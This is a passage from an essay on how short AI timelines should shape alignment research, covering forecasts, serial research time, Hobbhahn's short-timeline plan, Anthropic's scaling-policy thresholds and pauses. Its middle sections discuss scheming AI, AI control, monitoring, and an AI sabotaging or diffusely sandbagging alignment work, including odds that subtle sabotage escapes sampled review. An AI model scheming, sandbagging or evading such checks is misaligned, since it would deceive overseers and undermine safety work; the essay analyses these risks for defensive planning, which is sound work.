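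Even if these numbers are right, they don't change the worked example much. The example's dates are about a year after the end of 2027, close to 2035, and several years after 2045, but applying the multipliers anyway lowers the two-year share of the value only from 85% to about 80%. The change is small because the quality of the future differs by at most half between the two nearer dates, while total research differs by a factor of 7.5.

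The better argument for later dates is that money and skills can grow for longer, and organisations have time to use them well. Taylor and MacAskill also expect AI to advance more slowly after a late arrival, which would leave more time to use AI systems as researchers while people can still control them. A funder could then easily turn money into work by paying for as many copies as were useful.

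A later date would also give other people more time. By 2035, governments and large institutions might be spending so much on alignment that today's safety researchers would add little. Those researchers could also lose influence if a government took over the leading project or if Chinese companies moved ahead, since the researchers have fewer connections there.

Taylor and MacAskill therefore give different advice to different people. They think experienced researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage over AI takeover if AI arrives soon. In their view, funders have more leverage if it arrives closer to 2035, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in two years when there are too few trained people to hire. For work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively recommend planning for AI to arrive in 2045.

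This seems right for researchers. Funders can save money for a better opportunity, but an experienced alignment researcher who waits until 2035 will be too late to help in the two-year case. Delaney similarly argues that staff at leading AI companies and in key government jobs should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students more on long ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

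### How much does the exact date matter?

Small changes in a median forecast should hardly affect how much anyone values alignment research, because the chance of early arrival matters far more. Suppose three forecasters use the same assumptions about the field but give different probabilities to the three dates:

| Forecaster | 2 years | 8 years | 25 years | Median | Value of extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
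| A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 8 years | 100 |
| B | 30% | 15% | 55% | 25 years | 91 |
| C | 5% | 65% | 30% | 8 years | 39 |

Alignment research now has almost the same value under A and B, even though their medians are 17 years apart. Its value under C is less than half its value under A, although A and C have the same median.

Real forecasters are sometimes in the position of A and B. In August 2026, the AI Futures team's three forecasters had median dates for an Automated Coder that were up to two years apart, but each gave at least a 10% chance of one by June 2027. Their views on the value of research now should be closer than their medians suggest. In March 2026, Ord gave a later median, 2038, for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that was doubling the pace of science and technology. He still saw about a one-in-five chance of it within five years, and he strongly recommends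 that governments and others prepare for early arrival.

By the same reasoning, the mid-2026 shift of ten months in Metaculus's median forecast for weak general AI was a poor reason to change jobs. The shift would matter more if it had happened because forecasters saw a much higher chance of powerful AI within two years.

Whether a modest chance is enough depends on what else a researcher could do. Suppose alignment needs between 100 and 10 million researcher-years, with each tenfold range equally likely. Given the example's other inputs, one extra year of work now raises the chance of solving it in time by about 1 in 78,000. If failure had a one in ten chance of causing human extinction, that extra year would save about 10,000 lives in expectation, counting only the eight billion people alive today.

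Cutting the chance of arrival in two years from 30% to 3%, and moving the difference to the 25-year case, still leaves an expected benefit of about 2,500 lives. Few researchers could expect to do as much good in a year of ordinary work. So someone who thinks early arrival is unlikely can still consider alignment urgent, and arguments about whether the median is 2029 or 2034 seldom settle whether it is.

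The weak point of this calculation is its guesses about how hard alignment is and how likely failure is to kill everyone. Nobody has measured either, and each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction from misaligned AI is one in a million would get a result far below one life. The same kind of arithmetic also gives large results for work on other threats, such as engineered pandemics, so it doesn't show that alignment should come first.

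The date of AI's arrival matters more for projects that take years to produce results. Ord, who has written a book on existential risk, estimates that a new project of this kind would need about five years to have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that AI arrives before then, so the project would still have 80% of its expected value. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he accepted that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but he rejected advising everyone to work only on projects that produce results quickly.

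## How should alignment work change when time may be short?

A short deadline changes which alignment research is worth doing, as well as how much of it. If dangerous AI may arrive in two years, a project that needs ten years is unlikely to help, however much money it gets. Other projects can finish in months if enough people work on them.

### Which research can people hurry?

The difference is serial time, the calendar time research needs because some steps must wait for others. Suppose a project has *S* years of steps that must happen in order, plus *W* person-years of work that researchers can divide. With *N* researchers, it takes *S* + *W*/*N* years. The two imaginary projects below each have 20 person-years of divisible work, but the theory has ten years of ordered steps and the training method has three months.

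| Researchers | Time for the theory | Time for the training method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 years | 2.25 years |
| 20 | 11 years | 1.25 years |
| 40 | 10.5 years | 0.75 years |

No number of people could finish the theory in two years, but 12 could finish the training method.

Nobody has measured *S* for real alignment research, so the ranking below is a rough judgment.

| Kind of work | Need for serial time | What it can offer within two years |
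|---|---|---|
| Foundational theory | Very high | Well-posed problems that AI could continue |
| Interpretability | High for a full explanation, low for simple detectors | Detectors for deception and similar behaviour |
| Evaluation | Low for each test, but new models need new tests | Evidence on whether safeguards work |
| Training methods on current models | Low | Fixes for faults that people can measure |
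| Alignment research by AI | Low once the AI is good enough | A great deal of work, if people can check it |

Researchers in foundational theory look for results that hold for any AI, however capable, such as the conditions under which it would accept correction from people. Each result tends to depend on earlier ones, so extra researchers help less than they would in work that can be done in parallel.

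In interpretability, a full account of how a large model reaches its decisions may take many years. A probe is much quicker to build. It is a simple detector for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies lying, and a company can run thousands of probes with almost no extra computation.

Training methods give the fastest results. The AI agents that Chen, Wen and Kirchner set to work on alignment tested each method in about half an hour. But quick experiments steer researchers towards faults they can already measure. Lindsey warns that alignment training often generalises poorly, so a field that did only quick work could end up with no fixes for hidden faults, even if it fixed the visible ones very well.

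AI could also change the ranking by speeding up theory more than training experiments, because theory is mostly thinking, while the experiments have to wait for computers. If AI made each sequential step of the theory ten times faster, ten years of work would take one. A half-finished theory may therefore be worth having even if people could never complete it in time, because it gives the AIs that continue it a direction that people chose. AI's recent results in mathematics make it more plausible than it was a year ago that AI could finish such a theory. But checking a proof by computer establishes only that the theorem follows from its assumptions, which may not describe any real AI.

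### A plan for 2027

*What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research, is an attempt to choose work for a short deadline. He imagined an AI company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would follow any plan that delayed it by no more than three months. He assumed no breakthroughs in alignment, no treaties and no major new laws.

On those terms, Hobbhahn thought it essential that the company keep its model safe from theft and that the first AI to greatly speed up research not be successfully scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. That AI could then do most of the remaining alignment research, perhaps doing a century of human work in less than a year.

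His highest priorities were to keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, monitor it closely, find out when models scheme, build tests for all of this, and improve security. He also wanted far more work on control, which means getting useful work from a model safely while assuming it is scheming. To keep reasoning readable, he thought companies should accept double the running cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in high-stakes ones.

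Hobbhahn gave lower priority to basic research on interpretability and on supervising very capable AI. He wanted it to continue, but he thought working out the fundamentals first was too risky with two or three years left.

Companies now do much of what he proposed, though not necessarily because he proposed it. Anthropic is the easiest to check because its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and the risk report it published in August describe its safeguards.

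| Part of the plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Becoming less dependable in leading models, according to UK AISI |
| Monitoring | Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of models, as well as training and tests |
| Control | Anthropic uses sandboxes, code review and classifiers that can block a model's actions |
| Security against state hackers | Anthropic recommends it for the industry but doesn't promise it for itself |
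| Published safety plans | Anthropic publishes risk reports and a safety roadmap, and seeks outside review of the reports |

The parts of the plan that need few resources have gone better than those that need many. Hobbhahn wanted companies to reach SL4, the fourth of five security levels in a report by the research organisation RAND, by the time an AI could replace a top researcher. This level is meant to withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers. Anthropic says AI that can automate research would probably call for roughly SL4, but its plan is to complete "moonshot" security research projects. It had launched those projects by April 2026, but that is still far from having SL4 protection. Lifland and colleagues think if a company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and maybe the model itself.

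Security also shows why a long lead time isn't always a reason to drop a project. Hobbhahn points out that some security measures a company will need when it automates its research take years to build and may not feel urgent until that point. A company that expects to automate research in 2028 has to start building them now.

One reply to *What's the short timeline plan?* objects that the plan leaves out governments. If officials might act, some of the effort should go into showing them what models can do, preparing for emergencies and designing ways to verify an agreement. Another reply says that the plan has little on alignment itself. It adds that control can fail, and that monitoring helps only if the company would stop using a model it caught scheming. The concern about monitoring seems right, because a company that refuses to wait more than three months may also refuse to give up its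 best model. Hobbhahn himself noticed a similar inconsistency in the plan, which is that such a company might not accept a disadvantage in exchange for readable reasoning.

### Handing the research to AI

Hobbhahn's plan, like Leike's, leaves most of the alignment work to AI. This is attractive when time is short because a company can run thousands of copies of a model but can't train that many alignment researchers in a year.

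AI companies intend to build such researchers anyway. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. These are goals rather than forecasts. If OpenAI meets the second goal, people have about 15 months from December 2026 to learn how to check an AI's alignment research.

Checking AI's research is the hard part, because the AI that does it may itself be misaligned. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that once AI can automate research, it may also produce much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, and may be good enough at deception to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence at that point. Its August risk report already includes Claude's own review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

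Reviewers can catch a dishonest AI by checking only a sample of its work. Suppose it produces 100 results, five of which it has sabotaged, and reviewers examine 20 at random. They have a 68% chance of examining at least one sabotaged result. If a careful reviewer recognises sabotage half the time, the chance of catching the AI is 41%, and one catch may be enough reason to stop using it. But if the sabotage is so subtle that reviewers recognise it only 5% of the time, the chance of catching the AI falls to about 5%, and checking all 100 results would raise that to only 23%.

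The worst case may be an AI that does every alignment research task slightly worse than it could. No single result would look wrong, but the research as a whole would fall short. Anthropic calls this diffuse sandbagging, treats it as a separate danger, and thinks its safeguards would probably prevent it from causing a catastrophe.

One way to oversee an AI that people don't trust is to have a weaker AI that they do trust check its work. As Forethought points out, this works less well when AI improves quickly, because the checker falls further behind. If new generations of AI come every few months, a company may have to choose between a checker it trusts and one that can follow the work.

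So the best preparation for automated alignment research is human work on how to check it. Hobbhahn raises the more radical possibility that people should spend nearly all their time on concepts and write a hundred project proposals for AI to carry out later, though he says he hasn't thought this through. The proposals would be useful only if people could tell whether the AI had carried them out honestly.

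### Careers and training

A student who starts a five-year doctorate now will finish around the end of 2031. That is too late if companies automate AI research in 2027, but leaves several years to work if they do it in 2035. Forethought considers outreach to high-school and college students much less valuable if AI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035 or 2045. It says the same of supporting junior politicians, who need time to reach more influential offices, and expects an AI safety community in China to take a long time to build. Detailed plans that use existing methods are most valuable if AI arrives soon.

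The field still has reason to train people. Even if there is a 30% chance of dangerous AI within two years, there is a 70% chance of more time, and a field that recruited nobody in 2027 would have fewer trained people in the 2030s. Forethought also notes that work aimed at AI arriving early builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes later.

For a student, the sensible compromise is training that also produces something useful, such as a fellowship or a research job that could lead to a doctorate. What the student learns also matters, because AI can already do many of a junior researcher's experiments, and skill at running them may lose value before the student graduates. The ability to judge whether a result is true and whether it matters will probably stay useful for longer.

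### Triggers instead of dates

People who disagree about when AI will reach a certain level can still agree on what to do when it does. For example, a company might promise to have stronger security before its AI can do a month of skilled work. That promise is equally sensible whether AI reaches that level in 2027 or 2040.

The trigger has to go off early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build, and the company needs it when AI can complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) with 80% success. It must then start while the time horizon is much shorter:

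| The time horizon doubles every | Start when it reaches |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 51 hours |
| 4 months | 21 hours |
| 2 months | 2.6 hours |

METR's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's horizon at 80% success was roughly four to ten hours in September 2026. A company that expected doublings every two months would already be late. So even with a trigger, someone still has to predict how quickly AI will get from the trigger to the danger.

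### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was once the best-known plan of this kind. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

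The current policy still has thresholds. Under Anthropic's July 2026 wording, models reach the one for automated AI research if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also reach it if progress accelerates dramatically, which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the fastest extended pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research, and at double the pace it would otherwise expect.
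- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If more computing power and better algorithms together used to multiply effective compute by nine each year, at double the pace they would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up at less than double, while the private version said it might be higher. According to Brinsa, the private version also said its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and METR replied that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thinks the July models may already have crossed the threshold.

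Cotra goes further and thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it. She bases this on METR's assessment, and also quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

This measurement alone isn't conclusive. METR's index figure of 1.9 compares recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest pace over an extended period as its baseline. If that pace was 10% above the average, the figure would fall to about 1.7. But AI may already have been contributing to progress before October 2025, and removing its contribution from the earlier period would raise the figure.

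However, the wording favours Cotra, because it counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects and requires only that a large contribution from automation be plausible. METR puts that contribution at perhaps 80%. A company that says it may imminently reach a doubled pace, on a rising trend, is close to saying it expects to.

The answer has fewer consequences than it would have had in 2025, because reaching the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to a pause. Its plans for this stage include logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for problems, testing the alignment of its models, and publishing risk reports for outside review. These measures are useful, and several are already under way, but a company can do all of them without slowing down.

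Outsiders also learn late that a threshold has been crossed. METR did not publish its verdict on the models of 15 July until 5 November, almost four months later. If progress is twice as fast as before, a delay that long covers what used to take more than seven months. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, including the evidence that Anthropic withheld, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

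### Slowing down to gain time

If alignment research can't go fast enough, the alternative is to delay AI. Lifland and colleagues think that if a Superhuman AI Researcher is coming in 2027, it is incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, mainly because a misaligned AI researcher would be building its own successors. Ideally, they would have the whole industry pause first and governments then reach an international agreement.

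Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also urged AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. According to Brinsa, his first concern was that AI does more and more of the work of creating its successors. Amodei had earlier compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

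But Anthropic would slow down only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to a June report in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*. Anthropic argues in its policy that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument has some force, because the leading American companies were at most about two months apart early this year, and one that stopped for longer could lose its lead. But every company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

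OpenAI has shown that short pauses are possible. In August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, and from 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Pauses of this length are long enough to repair a faulty safeguard but too short for most research.

A longer pause would achieve more if it came after AI could speed up alignment research. Suppose companies stop building stronger models for six months but let alignment researchers use the existing ones. If AI makes those researchers ten times as fast, and experiments matter as much as labour, Cotra's square-root formula implies that research would go about 3.2 times as fast. The six months would then yield about 19 months of research at the old pace, compared with six if the pause came before AI could help.

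This favours pausing late, when the models are useful and closely resemble the dangerous ones. Waiting is risky, though, because the models may not be trustworthy helpers and companies may pause too late. Computing power would also keep growing during a pause, so development could jump ahead afterwards unless an agreement limited how quickly it resumed. A pause also helps only if people use it for alignment research.

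### The cost of a wrong forecast

Someone who acts on a short forecast that proves wrong loses credibility. If there is no Superhuman AI Researcher by 2028, officials who heard "2027" will be harder to persuade in 2032, even if the forecasters always said the date was uncertain. The field may also have neglected contacts in China, students and theory that it would need in the 2030s. It can recover from much of this with effort.

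Encouraging a race would be harder to undo. A government that hears superintelligence is a year away may conclude that it has to build it before its rivals do, and cut safety work to get it first. The forecast could then make dangerous AI arrive sooner. This is a reason to present an early date together with the case for verification and agreement, though nobody can control which part a government acts on.

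Acting on a long forecast that proves wrong could be worse. The security projects would be unfinished, nobody would have learned to check AI's research, and people preparing for 2035 would still be training. If a misaligned AI then took control, people couldn't try again. Slower work should still get some of the effort, though, because neglecting it could be just as fatal if AI arrives in 2035.

The natural answer is a mixture. Suppose quick work helps only if AI comes early and slow work only if it comes late, and each doubling of the money for the relevant kind adds the same amount to the chance of success. If *p* is the probability of early arrival and *x* the share of money that goes to quick work, the field should maximise *p* ln *x* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *x*). The best choice is *x* = *p*, so a 30% chance of early arrival justifies spending 30% on quick work. Other splits are as bad as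 losing part of the whole budget:

| Share spent on quick work | Loss if early arrival is 30% likely | Loss if it is 60% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 64% | 27% |

In both cases, splitting the budget evenly is nearly as good as the best split, while spending almost all of it on preparing for one arrival date can waste more than half the money. People who disagree about whether early arrival is 30% or 60% likely can therefore agree on roughly the same budget.

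Later donors will probably pay for some of the slow work, which is a reason to spend more of the budget on quick work now. Some projects, such as better security and ways of checking research done by AI, are useful whenever AI arrives, so they deserve money before projects whose value depends on the timing.

The proportions apply to the field as a whole. An individual researcher usually does better by specialising, and a good theorist needn't switch to evaluations just because the field needs more work on them.
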